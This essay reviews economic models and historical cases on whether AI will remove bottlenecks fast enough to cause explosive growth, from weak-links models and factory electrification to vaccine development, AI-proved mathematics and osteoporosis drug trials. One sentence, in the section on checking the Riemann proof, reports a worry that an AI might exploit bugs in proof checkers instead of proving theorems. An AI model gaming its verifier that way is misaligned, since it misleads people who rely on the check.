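Φ ≈ (0.5 + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3

The 1.43 is 1/(1 − σ), and the rates are in per cent a year. Φ reaches 1 when machines take over 1.75 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. The historical estimate is 1.7 per cent, but it comes from a chatbot's reading of industrial history, which is far too imprecise to distinguish between the two figures. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic". When they halve the automation rate as a check, the estimated lead of machines over people in private business drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

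Whether Φ is above or below 1 makes little difference to the next few decades, because the acceleration is very slow when Φ is near 1. Other changes matter sooner. In the earlier version, Jones and Tonetti tried a single permanent increase of 25 per cent in research productivity. Twenty years later, income was 22 per cent above the old trend instead of 4 per cent, which adds about a percentage point to growth in each of those years. They call the size of the increase somewhat arbitrary, but it is modest compared with what many people expect AI to do for research.

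The 75-year estimate assumes that AI continues the automation trend of 1950 to 2023. People who expect a fast takeoff reject that assumption, so the estimate should not reassure anyone much.

### Jones in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*

In *AI and Our Economic Future*, published in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones relies less on a single calibration and describes two possible futures for the next 25 to 30 years. In one, AI agents speed up research, design better robots and raise growth, in some models to more than 10 per cent a year. In the other, AI is the latest in a series of great inventions that have kept American growth at about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and growth might have fallen without it. Jones expects something in between.

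Jones insists that slowing AI's effects does not cancel them. He thinks growth might exceed 5 per cent a year, more than double the historical rate, if machines eventually take over nearly all the weak links. But at a growth rate just above 5 per cent, income would still take about fourteen years to double, which is too slow to count as a takeoff by Christiano's test.

In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the journal's managing editor finds in the article "strong reasons to believe" the claim in his title. That claim covers only the wait, so growth could stay modest until 2045 and then either rise steeply or remain modest. Jones's slides from May 2026 are clearer about both the wait and what follows it. He writes that growth could explode "but slowly!", and that a change can take thirty years instead of five and still be very large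 in the end. His example of a slow change is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than twenty years after the American military's 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

Jones has since taken leave from Stanford, starting 30 June 2026, to work for the AI company Anthropic. According to the article's disclosure, the company approached him only once the text was in proof.

### Explosive growth despite bottlenecks

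Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a much faster result. They model research as a network of sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. For instance, better software might help people design chips, and better chips would help people write software. Research progress feeds back into further research in two ways. It makes research more productive directly, and it raises economic output, which pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find.

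Davidson and his co-authors fit a simple simulation to recent trends in AI progress. With AI doing all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, growth reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that it becomes infinite in the equations. They add that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, the economists Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) contrast this with Jones and Tonetti, for whom weak links slow growth. The two papers do differ on dates, but in both, growth explodes when feedback outweighs diminishing returns. Jones and Tonetti also get an explosion despite weak links when they let the whole economy automate like the computer industry. The six-year figure from Davidson and colleagues assumes that AI already does all software research, so it describes how fast the bottleneck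 is removed after that point and leaves out the time needed to reach it.

### The assumptions that separate the models

One difference is how the feedback works. Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, and new ideas speed up research only by raising output, a fixed share of which pays for research. A better AI system therefore has to make the whole economy richer before it can do much to improve the next one, so bottlenecks in work such as kindergarten teaching and electrical work slow this feedback too. Coey objects that such a model cannot represent AI improving itself, because it does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. In the network model, software research can speed up software research directly, which is surely closer to how AI companies work. Whether this feedback would also raise output in construction or nursing depends on the links between sectors, and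 there is much less evidence about those.

The models could also differ in how fast ideas get harder to find. In Jones and Tonetti's calibration, a permanent doubling of research spending eventually adds only about 26 per cent to the stock of ideas. Coey suspects that AI will change this relationship by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. If the same doubling added 41 per cent and nothing else changed, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4. He admits that the evidence so far is anecdotal.

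Coey also questions the assumption that, within a task, machines can replace people but not help them. Jones and Tonetti assume that people's own improvement is 0.5 per cent a year, a figure they chose "via introspection" to fit low historical estimates. An electrician whose headset identifies every cable might improve much faster than that for a while, even if no robot ever replaces her.

The assumption that matters most is probably the speed of automation, and the Jones and Tonetti model allows a rough calculation of how fast is fast enough. Assume that displaced people move to the remaining human tasks and do them as well as the people already there, and that machines expand enough to keep labour's share of income constant. If machines take over a proportion x of the human tasks each year, then

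growth of income per person ≈ people's own improvement + x/(1 − σ)

With σ at 0.3 and x at the historical 1.7 per cent, automation contributes about 2.4 points of growth a year. Growth of 30 per cent a year, roughly the threshold for calling it explosive, requires x to be about 18 per cent. The number of tasks left to humans would then halve every four years instead of every forty.

By this calculation, raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 would lift automation's contribution from 2.1 to 3.4 points a year, while a tenfold rise in x would multiply it by ten. Bayesian Investor nevertheless attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to the low σ (by then 0.2) and hardly at all to the automation rate, though Bayesian Investor's own forecast rightly depends on the automation rate instead.

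Jones and Tonetti describe their two runs as extremes, with reality likely to be a mix. The slow run may well be near the bottom of the plausible range, but the fast one is a doubtful upper limit. In the computer industry, machines took over about 4 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. The whole economy would match that if, within ten years, AI took over a third of the work people now do, and many AI researchers expect more. The industry data behind the estimates end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents could do much. Jones reports measurements by the research organisation METR showing that, in 2020, AI succeeded half the time at software tasks that take a person about nine seconds. That task length rose to about eleven minutes by June 2024 and about twelve hours by mid-2026.

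Bayesian Investor expects the same pattern in physical work. This extrapolates further than it may seem, because METR measured software projects, and a program can get better at those without anyone building robots. A burst of automation also leads to explosive growth only if it continues. If AI took over office work in ten years and the pace of automation then fell back to 1.7 per cent a year, the economy would grow quickly for a decade and then about as slowly as before, from a higher level.

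## What has made bottlenecks disappear in the past

Studying specific bottlenecks that have ended is a better way to learn what people were doing while they lasted and how much better thinking could have shortened them. The growth models above either extend past rates of automation or assume new ones, and neither approach explains these things.

### Five ways a bottleneck can end

| How it ends | What changes | Example |
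|---|---|---|
| Automation | A machine does the scarce task, and the rest of the process stays much the same | Automatic exchanges connected telephone calls in place of human operators |
| Expansion | More people, machines or materials do the task in the same way | A country trains more electricians or opens another copper mine |
| Substitution | A different input or product meets the same need | Lithium-ion batteries replaced nickel-based ones in cars |
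| Redesign | The process changes so that it no longer needs the task | Factories put a motor on each machine and got rid of their overhead shafts |
| Rule change | Somebody gets permission to do what was already possible | The American government opened its satellite navigation system, GPS, to the public |

We can classify a new case by what happens to the scarce task once the bottleneck is gone. If a machine has taken it over, the bottleneck ended by automation. If the same kinds of workers or mines supply more, it ended by expansion. If nobody does the task any more, either something else now meets the need (substitution) or the need has gone (redesign). A rule change is different because the ability to do the task already existed.

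Bottlenecks have often disappeared through a mix of technical progress and government action. *Bottlenecks* (Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, 2024) gives batteries as an example. Lithium-ion cells date from 1973, but the Toyota Prius launched in 1997 with a nickel-based battery that assisted a petrol engine. According to Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns*, clean-energy laws revived carmakers' interest in electric vehicles in the 1990s, and the 2009 Recovery Act put billions into batteries and charging stations. GPS needed both permission for public use and more satellites. It became open to everyone in 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, but the full set of satellites was not in orbit until the mid-1990s.

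### Thinking, testing, building and adoption

The time it takes to remove a bottleneck can be split into four stages. *Thinking* covers research, design, planning and coordination. *Testing* means finding out whether the solution works in practice. *Building* means producing the necessary equipment, factories and materials. *Adoption* means putting the solution into use, which is mostly tedious work.

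Suppose removing a bottleneck takes twenty years, with twelve spent on thinking and coordination, three on testing, three on building and two on adoption. Unlimited thinking would eliminate the first twelve years but leave the other eight, so Amdahl's law limits the speedup to a factor of 2.5.

How abruptly a bottleneck ends depends on the last two stages, because the scarce thing becomes plentiful only once people build and adopt the solution. In the earlier two-task example, if the scarce task becomes ten times as plentiful over those five years, output grows by about 56 per cent a year, which is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test.

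The eight years could be too high, since better thinking may also shorten the other stages. A well-designed experiment needs fewer repeats, and a well-designed factory goes up faster. If the last three stages each took half as long, the total would be four years. Eight years could also be too low. Coordination requires answers from other people, and even a brilliant planner has to wait for a slow supplier. The stages also overlap. If engineers did some of their thinking while tests were running, removing the thinking would save less than twelve years.

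### Factory electrification

In a nineteenth-century factory, a steam engine or water wheel turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried power from the shaft down to the machines. Devine explains in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* that the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, regardless of the order of the work. The shaft turned all day even if only a few machines were running, and if it broke, every machine in the room stopped.

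Thomas Edison's company began selling electricity in 1882, and factories probably first used electric motors a year later. At first, owners put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. This could save only a little money, because energy made up about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs.

In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding urged manufacturers to split their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady soon worked this way, with 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in total. Spaulding also pointed out that a printing house could already do without shafts by giving each press its own motor. The US Government Printing Office made this change within a few years. Its output rose by 15 per cent, and it found room for forty more presses in the same building.

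Most engineers still thought that giving every machine its own motor was going too far. Each motor had to be strong enough for its machine's heaviest work, so the motors together needed five to seven times the capacity of one shared motor. The machines were also unsuitable. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their products for individual motors, and a textbook from 1928 still described the built-in motor as a trend. Individual motors became the usual arrangement some time after the First World War.

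Devine's figures show how long the gain took to arrive.

| Year | Share of machine-driving power from electric motors | Growth in manufacturing output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 27% |
| 1899 | 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 72% |

By 1919 more than half of the power was electric, but productivity growth had, if anything, slowed. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose more than it had in the previous thirty.

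In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) attribute most of the delay to old factories that still worked. An owner with a sound steam plant in a multi-storey building had little reason to scrap it. In the 1920s, when investment was high, firms built new single-storey plants in which materials moved in a line from one machine to the next. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 broad industry groups, so the cause was probably common to most manufacturers.

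David and Wright date the large fall in the price of power to the years after 1914–17, when regional utilities built big central stations and largely escaped regulation by town governments. For many factories, then, cheap power came only a few years before the surge. People often tell this story as if cheap power had been available for decades before factories made good use of it, but that was true near a good waterfall and not in most of the country.

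*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) tests this by comparing industries that used a lot of energy with those that used little, in counties near and far from hydroelectric plants. Near the plants, the energy-intensive industries were already pulling ahead in productivity by 1900, and by 1920 the difference was about 10 per cent. Firms there also changed their equipment and mix of jobs within ten years of electricity's arrival. When Fiszbein and colleagues compare industries nationwide without considering location, they find the familiar long delay.

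Records from individual factories support both explanations. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, follows cotton mills in North Carolina, where the share using electricity rose from 5 per cent in 1905 to 83 per cent in 1926. Mills that electrified raised output per worker by about 10 per cent relative to those that did not. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were more productive than those that kept some steam or water power. In other industries, factories were more likely to electrify if they were within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant or had more capital.

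A gain of 10 per cent per mill is much too small to explain a 72 per cent rise across manufacturing. Assembly lines were also spreading in that decade, and the end of mass immigration had made labour expensive, which David and Wright treat as a second main cause of the surge. Damron cites estimates that electrification accounts for a quarter to a half of the 1920s growth in manufacturing's *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to all inputs combined rather than to labour alone.

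Building and adoption took longest. Spaulding described a factory without shafts in 1891, and printers had shown that it worked by 1899. Most of the next 25 years went into power stations, transmission lines, new machine tools and new buildings. Redesigning factories did the most to end the bottleneck, but that had to wait for the power supply to expand, which depended partly on a rule change.

### The transistor

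Until the 1950s, electronics depended on vacuum tubes and electromechanical switches, which were bulky, fragile and slow. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, contained about 18,000 tubes, and its operators spent much of their time finding burned-out ones. The telephone network had a similar problem with its switches. In the 1930s, Mervin Kelly of Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, began looking for a replacement with no moving parts.

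The war interrupted this research. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first working transistor at Bell Labs in December 1947, but it was delicate and hard to reproduce. Bell Labs demonstrated a sturdier design in 1951, transistor hearing aids were on sale by 1953, and a pocket radio followed in 1954. By the end of 1959, IBM was delivering large computers that used transistors instead of tubes.

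Substituting transistors for tubes exposed another bottleneck. A computer with tens of thousands of transistors needed people to solder hundreds of thousands of connections by hand, and a single bad joint could stop the machine. Engineers made most of this soldering unnecessary with a redesign, the integrated circuit, which was invented in 1958 and 1959 and puts many transistors and their wiring on one piece of material.

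Which stage took longest depends on the product. For transistor radios it was thinking. The research took about a decade that included a war, and the radios were in shops seven years after the transistor was invented. For telephone exchanges it was adoption. The Bell companies did not open their first large electronic exchange for regular service until 1965, and they were still replacing electromechanical ones in the 1980s. Adoption was slow because a new exchange had to work with the whole existing network and run for decades with hardly any interruption, and because the old exchanges still worked, as the steam plants had.

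### Uneven innovation among suppliers

Famous inventions are an unrepresentative sample, so evidence from many ordinary industries would help. Acemoglu and colleagues look for bottlenecks in 462 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2007. They hypothesize that an industry has trouble innovating unless its suppliers all improve together. For example, better engine software does little for an electric car if its battery hasn't improved.

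For each industry and each five-year period, they identify the industry's suppliers and how much it spent on each. They then calculate the average growth in the suppliers' total factor productivity and the variance of that growth, which measures how much it differed between suppliers. They ask whether, among industries with the same average supplier growth, those with higher variance improved more slowly.

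Suppose an industry divides its spending equally between two suppliers. If both become 10 per cent more productive over five years, the variance of their productivity growth is zero. If one improves by 20 per cent and the other not at all, the average is still 10 per cent, but the variance is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The baseline estimate multiplies this variance by −0.744, so the industry's own productivity grows by about 0.7 percentage points less over the five years than if both suppliers had improved equally. That is a large reduction, because the average manufacturing industry's productivity grew by only 1.8 points over five years.

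The variance in productivity growth among manufacturing industries has roughly tripled since the early 1970s, largely because productivity grew faster in computers and electronics than in other industries. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that if suppliers' progress had stayed as even as it was in 1977–87, manufacturing productivity would have grown about twice as fast in 1997–2007. Makers of pharmaceuticals and turbine generators were among the lagging suppliers that held other industries back most.

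In the study's model, a lagging supplier slows growth by making new inventions less frequent in the industries that buy from it. This differs somewhat from the weak links of Jones and Tonetti, because σ is 1 in this model, so a scarce input does not cap output.

The finding is disputed. Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, repeat the analysis with better but less detailed data and find that uneven innovation is, if anything, good for growth. They also object that the original data do not show well-known changes in American productivity growth, such as the acceleration of the mid-1990s. Their result does not refute the hypothesis, because broad industry categories could hide the imbalances that matter. But an effect that changes sign with the data set is weak support for any forecast. Acemoglu and colleagues find a similar pattern in patents, which helps their case a little,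 but the pattern mostly disappears when they leave out the patent class that includes computers.

Even if the finding is right, it is weak evidence about AI. The data end in 2007, when people did nearly all research, and the study does not measure how long a lagging industry stays behind. It also does not establish whether inventors tend to move towards bottlenecks or towards fields that are already doing well. Acemoglu and colleagues predict "a rapid takeoff in aggregate productivity" if the laggards catch up, but admit that this may be rash. Besiroglu's argument about a backlog of gains has the same structure, but Acemoglu and colleagues mean a recovery from slow productivity growth, which is far from explosive growth.

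### Eleven months for a vaccine

People can remove a bottleneck much faster than usual if they want to badly enough. Before 2020, the fastest-developed vaccine on record was the mumps vaccine, which took about four years in the 1960s. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus around 10 January 2020, and by 13 January Moderna and US government scientists had settled on a vaccine design. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. A trial with 30,000 people began on 27 July, and the US regulator authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December.

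The design took only a few days of those eleven months, but researchers had already done much of the thinking. By 2005 they had found out how to modify messenger RNA, the vaccine's active ingredient, so that the body would tolerate it, and by 2017 they had learned how to stabilise the key protein of a related coronavirus. If we count from 2005, thinking took longer than any other stage.

In 2020, people sped up vaccine development mostly by cutting the time spent waiting. Companies prepared each phase of the trials before the previous one was over, and regulators reviewed results as they came in. The American government committed more than $10 billion to several vaccines, and factories began making doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. That risked wasting a lot of money, but it let production and testing happen at the same time. Some delays remained because the second dose had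 to come four weeks after the first, and researchers could not tell whether the vaccine worked until enough volunteers had caught the disease.

In much of the world, building and adoption then took longer than all the earlier stages together. At the end of 2021, a year after the first authorisations of Covid-19 vaccines, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

Trial sites, inspectors and factories also gave the vaccines priority over almost everything else, so other medicines had to wait. A government can do that for a handful of products, but if an economy had to clear thousands of bottlenecks at once, it could not give them all priority.

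### When the labour doing the removing multiplies

In all these cases the number of engineers and scientists grew by a few per cent a year at most. AI could multiply their labour many times over, so the length of past bottlenecks is a poor guide to any stage spent mainly waiting for scarce experts. A shortage of experts caused some of the delay in electrification. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company was lending motors to factories and doing the engineering work for free, presumably because few factories had anyone who could do it. With unlimited engineers, toolmakers might have redesigned every lathe in the 1890s.

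Factory owners would still have needed turbines, copper and new buildings, and would still have had working steam plants they were reluctant to scrap. That reluctance depends on how much there is to gain. An owner who expects 10 per cent more output per worker may sensibly wait until the old mill wears out, but one who expects ten times as much will probably tear it down, if a bank will lend the money. If AI offers much larger gains than electricity did, people should adopt it faster for that reason alone, though they would all be competing for the same builders.

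The selection of cases is also biased towards optimism, because electrification, the transistor and the vaccines were all successes. Airliners still cross the Atlantic no faster than they did in 1960, despite sixty years of better engineering and the expensive attempt at supersonic travel with Concorde. A fair sample would include many bottlenecks like this one, which haven't ended yet and could last for an unknown length of time.

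History is most useful for estimating how long stages take when more thinking does not directly speed them up, such as pouring concrete, making turbines and waiting for trial volunteers to fall ill. Even these estimates depend on machines and buildings multiplying at roughly their old pace. If robots could build more robots and factories as quickly as AI systems could design them, building times from the 1920s would no longer be much of a guide.

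## The case that more thinking removes bottlenecks

In the historical cases, people spent part of the wait working out what to build and part of it building. Those who expect AI to clear bottlenecks quickly argue that most of the delay comes from thinking that still has to be done, and that AI will make thinking abundant. Where a step stays slow, they expect AI to find a way around it. They conclude that bottlenecks should clear quickly once AI can do research as well as people can.

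According to Programmable Mutter's *The engineer as magus*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei thinks powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years by designing experiments and running them with lab robots. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if the steps AI cannot shorten took up at most a tenth of the original time.

### How much of the delay is thinking

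*The costs of caution*, an essay from Planned Obsolescence, points out that every field has dozens of useful problems that nobody is working on because there aren't enough people. There are tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers today, and AI could supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions. The essay argues that anyone who thinks people might cure cancer by 2200 should expect a good chance of a cure within years of such AI arriving.

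A reader objected that the number of researchers is often not what limits medicine, citing the Covid-19 vaccine. Teslo adds the example of London in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). The city is short of homes even though builders have known how to build them for centuries. In the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, the physician Emilia Javorsky blames slow progress against cancer on the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives more than on a lack of intelligence.

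The vaccine is a weaker counterexample than it looks, since its quick design relied on many years of earlier research. London's housing is a stronger one because what's missing is permission to build. Cancer falls in between. Nobody knows how to cure most advanced cancers, so a lot of thinking remains to be done, and the complexity that Javorsky describes is partly a reason to do more of it. But if the missing data are about what happens inside patients, better thinking cannot fully make up for them.

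### Davidson's cancer cure

Davidson replied to the reader in a comment under *The costs of caution*. He supposes that AI that can do everything human researchers do arrives in 2035, and that people would otherwise have cured cancer in 2200. Even if trials, manufacturing and distribution still take years, he says, the cure could arrive in 2040.

He also thinks AI could shorten those last years. It might find extremely reliable ways to verify that a drug works without testing it on people. Regulators might then change their requirements, or patients might buy the drug sooner in countries where that is legal. For manufacturing, he imagines 100 million of the most competent people working remotely on the supply of Covid vaccines. They could have planned the best use of every American factory and lorry, recruited and trained new workers, and told everyone in real time what to do next. More speculatively,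 AI might soon design robots to do the physical work.

In Davidson's example, these shortcuts could save at most five years, so the claim that AI brings the cure forward by many decades does not depend on them. Even if the last steps took fifteen years instead of five, the cure would arrive in 2050, still 150 years early.

The speed of takeoff, however, depends far more on the years still needed after AI arrives than on the 160 that AI saves. A cure in 2075 would come 125 years early, but patients would still have waited forty years after the AI arrived. Someone can therefore accept that AI will bring medicine forward by a century and still expect a slow takeoff.

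Whether 165 years of research could fit into five depends on how progress responds to effort. *The costs of caution* forecasts more than a thousand times as much effort. If research sped up by the same factor, the 165 years would shrink to two months. If its speed rose only with the square root of effort, they would shrink to about five years. But if a tenth of the original 165 years were unavoidable waiting, for tumours to respond or for patients to relapse, more than sixteen years would remain however many researchers there were. The research could finish by 2040 without shortening any of the waiting only if waiting made up no more than 3 per cent of the 165 years.

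A hundred teams can wait for a hundred experiments at once. Only experiments that depend on earlier results have to come one after another. With enough researchers, it might also be worth preparing for every likely result in advance, so that the next experiment can start immediately.

Davidson's idea of verifying drugs without human trials would probably require more human testing first. Teslo points out that most AI systems for drug discovery learn mainly from cells in dishes and from animals, which are imperfect guides to people. To predict human results with near certainty, AI would need much more data from humans, and most of that would come from small early trials.

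### Whether more thinkers mean faster progress

A million AI researchers may achieve much less than a million times what one can. In his conversation with Epoch AI, Trammell gives the example of an assembly line. Extra engineers will find improvements faster, but there is a limit to what any number of them can achieve in five minutes. The growth model behind most forecasts of explosive growth has no such limit, and Trammell thinks that can't be right.

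He attributes the limit mostly to slow communication between brains. People working on a large project have only a faint idea of how their part fits into the whole. An example from Pamela Mishkin, then at OpenAI, shows how this can hold up automation. She had to write Trammell an email and then discuss it with him on a video call. An AI could have written the email, but she would have had to study its choice of terms before the call, so it was quicker to write it herself. In such a case, AI that can do only half of somebody's tasks saves no time, and all the savings come at once when it can do the other half too.

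Trammell argues that slow communication could also be a reason to expect faster growth than the models predict. If it has held research back all along and the models omit it, they also omit the growth that would come from relieving this bottleneck. Writing and the internet relieved it a little. A single AI system with an enormous memory might relieve it much more, because it could do the work of four employees who would otherwise have to explain things to each other. Forecasts that overlook a bottleneck can therefore be too fast or too slow, depending on whether AI removes it.

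There is little evidence yet on how well such large, integrated minds would work. Current systems often divide a project among many agents that write notes to each other, which seems to recreate the problem human teams have. In a 2026 essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra guesses that if teams of these agents had to replace all the human researchers at an AI company, they would get stuck within weeks.

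### Cotra's argument that automation compounds

Cotra does not expect them to stay stuck for long. Her essay defines three thresholds for AI in any sector of the economy. AI is *adequate* when it can make at least some progress with no people involved. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would slow the sector more than removing the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would speed the sector up, as it would in computer chess.

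She expects AI research to become adequate within a couple of years, and to reach parity perhaps two years later. AI companies would then have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands, and she thinks supremacy would follow within another year. The resulting systems could learn new skills from far less data than today's need, including how to operate robots, mines and chip factories, so automating AI research would also help automate physical work.

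In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, she predicted that by the early 2030s AI would probably outdo the best human experts at every task people can do remotely. Such AI could direct human workers to build robots. She thinks that within another year or two, it might control enough machines to produce its own chips and gather its own raw materials.

People who expect slower change point to the long record of 2 per cent growth, and add that somebody could have predicted a boom from television or computers too. Cotra replies that the bottlenecks they name might keep growth below some extreme peak, such as 1,000 per cent a year, but don't justify a ceiling of 2 or even 10 per cent.

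That is a good reply to anyone who expects a permanent cap on growth, but not to someone who expects a thirty-year delay. Cotra's account is also much more detailed about research than about what comes afterwards. She writes that once the AI is good enough, automating chip and power production would mainly require putting AI in enough places and manufacturing enough machines for it to operate. Many sceptics would agree, and would add that deploying the AI and manufacturing the machines is the slow part.

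### People as the hands

AI could affect physical work before robots are available. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a first phase of *AI-directed human labour*, in which AI plans and supervises while people do the physical work. Workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones, so that the AI could watch them and advise each of them in real time. It would also use the recordings to improve how whole factories run, and would adjust everyone's plans when something went wrong. On a building site, for example, it might talk a novice through wiring a socket, or send the carpenters elsewhere when the timber was late.

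Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold.

| Source of the gain | Increase | Reason for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 times | The top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | People whose office work AI has taken over move to manual jobs |

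The figures multiply to twelve, which Forethought rounds to ten and calls uncertain. The factor of three for better-run firms is probably the weakest figure. Some of the best firms presumably also have better machines, locations and products, and AI advice cannot give every company the best location.

Having AI direct workers would ease shortages of skill and coordination. If novices could do most electrical work under instruction, a shortage of electricians might last months instead of the years it takes to train them. But AI direction would not create more people. Moving office workers into manual jobs would provide only a one-time increase in manual labor, and each person could still do only a limited amount of physical work.

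It would not directly supply machines or materials either. Builders who work twice as fast need twice as many bricks, and a kiln that already runs day and night can't fire many more, even if its staff get better advice. If machines and materials together matter as much as labour and σ is 0.5, making labour alone ten times as effective raises output by only 82 per cent. The true figure would be higher because better-run firms would also get more out of their machines, but a tenfold gain in output needs a lot more equipment or much better use of existing equipment.

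Even a full tenfold gain would count as a fast takeoff only if people adopted the system within about three years. The gain would also come only once, so further growth would need more machines, including robots that can replace the people.

AI can also only pass on skills it has. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving behind the machines and the textbooks. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because much of what those workers know is not written down. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. The cameras in Forethought's scenario would help record this knowledge, provided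 the experts wear them before they retire.

Lee agrees that AI directing people through earpieces could run a whole society a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people would refuse to live like that. Cotra thinks thousands of people might be enough if millions of robots did most of the work. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the tasks that robots can't finish are scattered around the world and need people on site, for example at a mine in Chile.

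### Whether AI has to automate everything

Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, calls full automation the weakest point in his case that AI could have an enormous impact. AI might do 99 per cent of what scientific progress requires and still be unable to run the experiments it proposes or get permission for them.

The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the weak-links model) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that the speed-up in any field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. If the formula from the weak-links model also applies to research, and AI has unlimited productivity at 99 per cent of the tasks by value, research becomes about 7 times faster when σ is 0.3 and 100 times faster when σ is 0.5. A thousandfold speed-up would require AI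 to do some of the remaining 1 per cent.

Karnofsky replies that extreme automation doesn't have to cover the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to develop ever more efficient computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that could build more computers where energy and metal are plentiful. These would help produce one another, so energy, materials and computing power could grow explosively even if people still did all the teaching and hairdressing. Restrepo's concept of accessory work formalizes the same idea, since output can grow without limit while people still do that work.

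Even a short list of products can require a very long list of tasks. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, doubted that anyone could separate chips and energy from the rest of the economy, because somebody has to mine the ores and organise transport. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn most of these jobs together, much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time. If she is right, Karnofsky's short list may be enough. But the argument then depends on having plenty of capable robots, and more thinking helps only as far as it speeds up their design and production.

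### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good test of whether AI can supply thinking that people could not. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that finding it took months of repeated work under expert guidance, whereas most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

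Other problems were solved even faster. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes an AI system that, on the third day of its run, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, than the one OpenAI had released in September.

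Checking the Riemann proof took about a day, although the proof is 17 million lines of code. No one had to build anything or wait for anything to grow. Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of volunteers compiled the code and that several independent programs accepted the proof.

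The checking programs had nearly become a bottleneck themselves. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in them during 2026, and some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner began experimenting during a leave that started in July, and by November he had created a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. Volunteers then used it on the Riemann proof. Programming was enough to remove this new bottleneck within months.

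Human understanding remains a bottleneck even here, because mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true. Written versions of the proof run to more than 250,000 pages, so someone reading fifty pages a day would need almost fourteen years. Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects distilling the ideas to take years. AI may well shorten that by writing better explanations, but people will still have to read them.

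These results are strong evidence that AI can make difficult thinking abundant, but much weaker evidence that abundant thinking can get around slow physical steps, because mathematics involves hardly any such steps.

### Drug trials for weak bones

Researchers already have an unusually good way to predict which drugs will work for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Teslo explains that rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after the menopause, and respond similarly to drugs. Large final-stage trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed 83.7 per cent of the time, against an average of 57.8 per cent for all diseases.

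Those trials still typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Only two new drugs are now in late-stage development. Amodei has speculated that trials might take a year once AI designs better drugs, but Teslo replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its duration.

The trials take so long because few patients break a bone in any one year. Suppose 1 per cent of patients on the existing treatment do so each year, and a new drug would prevent a fifth of those fractures. With 6,000 patients in each group, doctors would see about 60 fractures against 48 after one year, a difference that could easily be chance. After three years they would see about 180 against 144, which only just passes the usual statistical test. The fractures would not happen any sooner if researchers knew in advance that the drug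 probably works.

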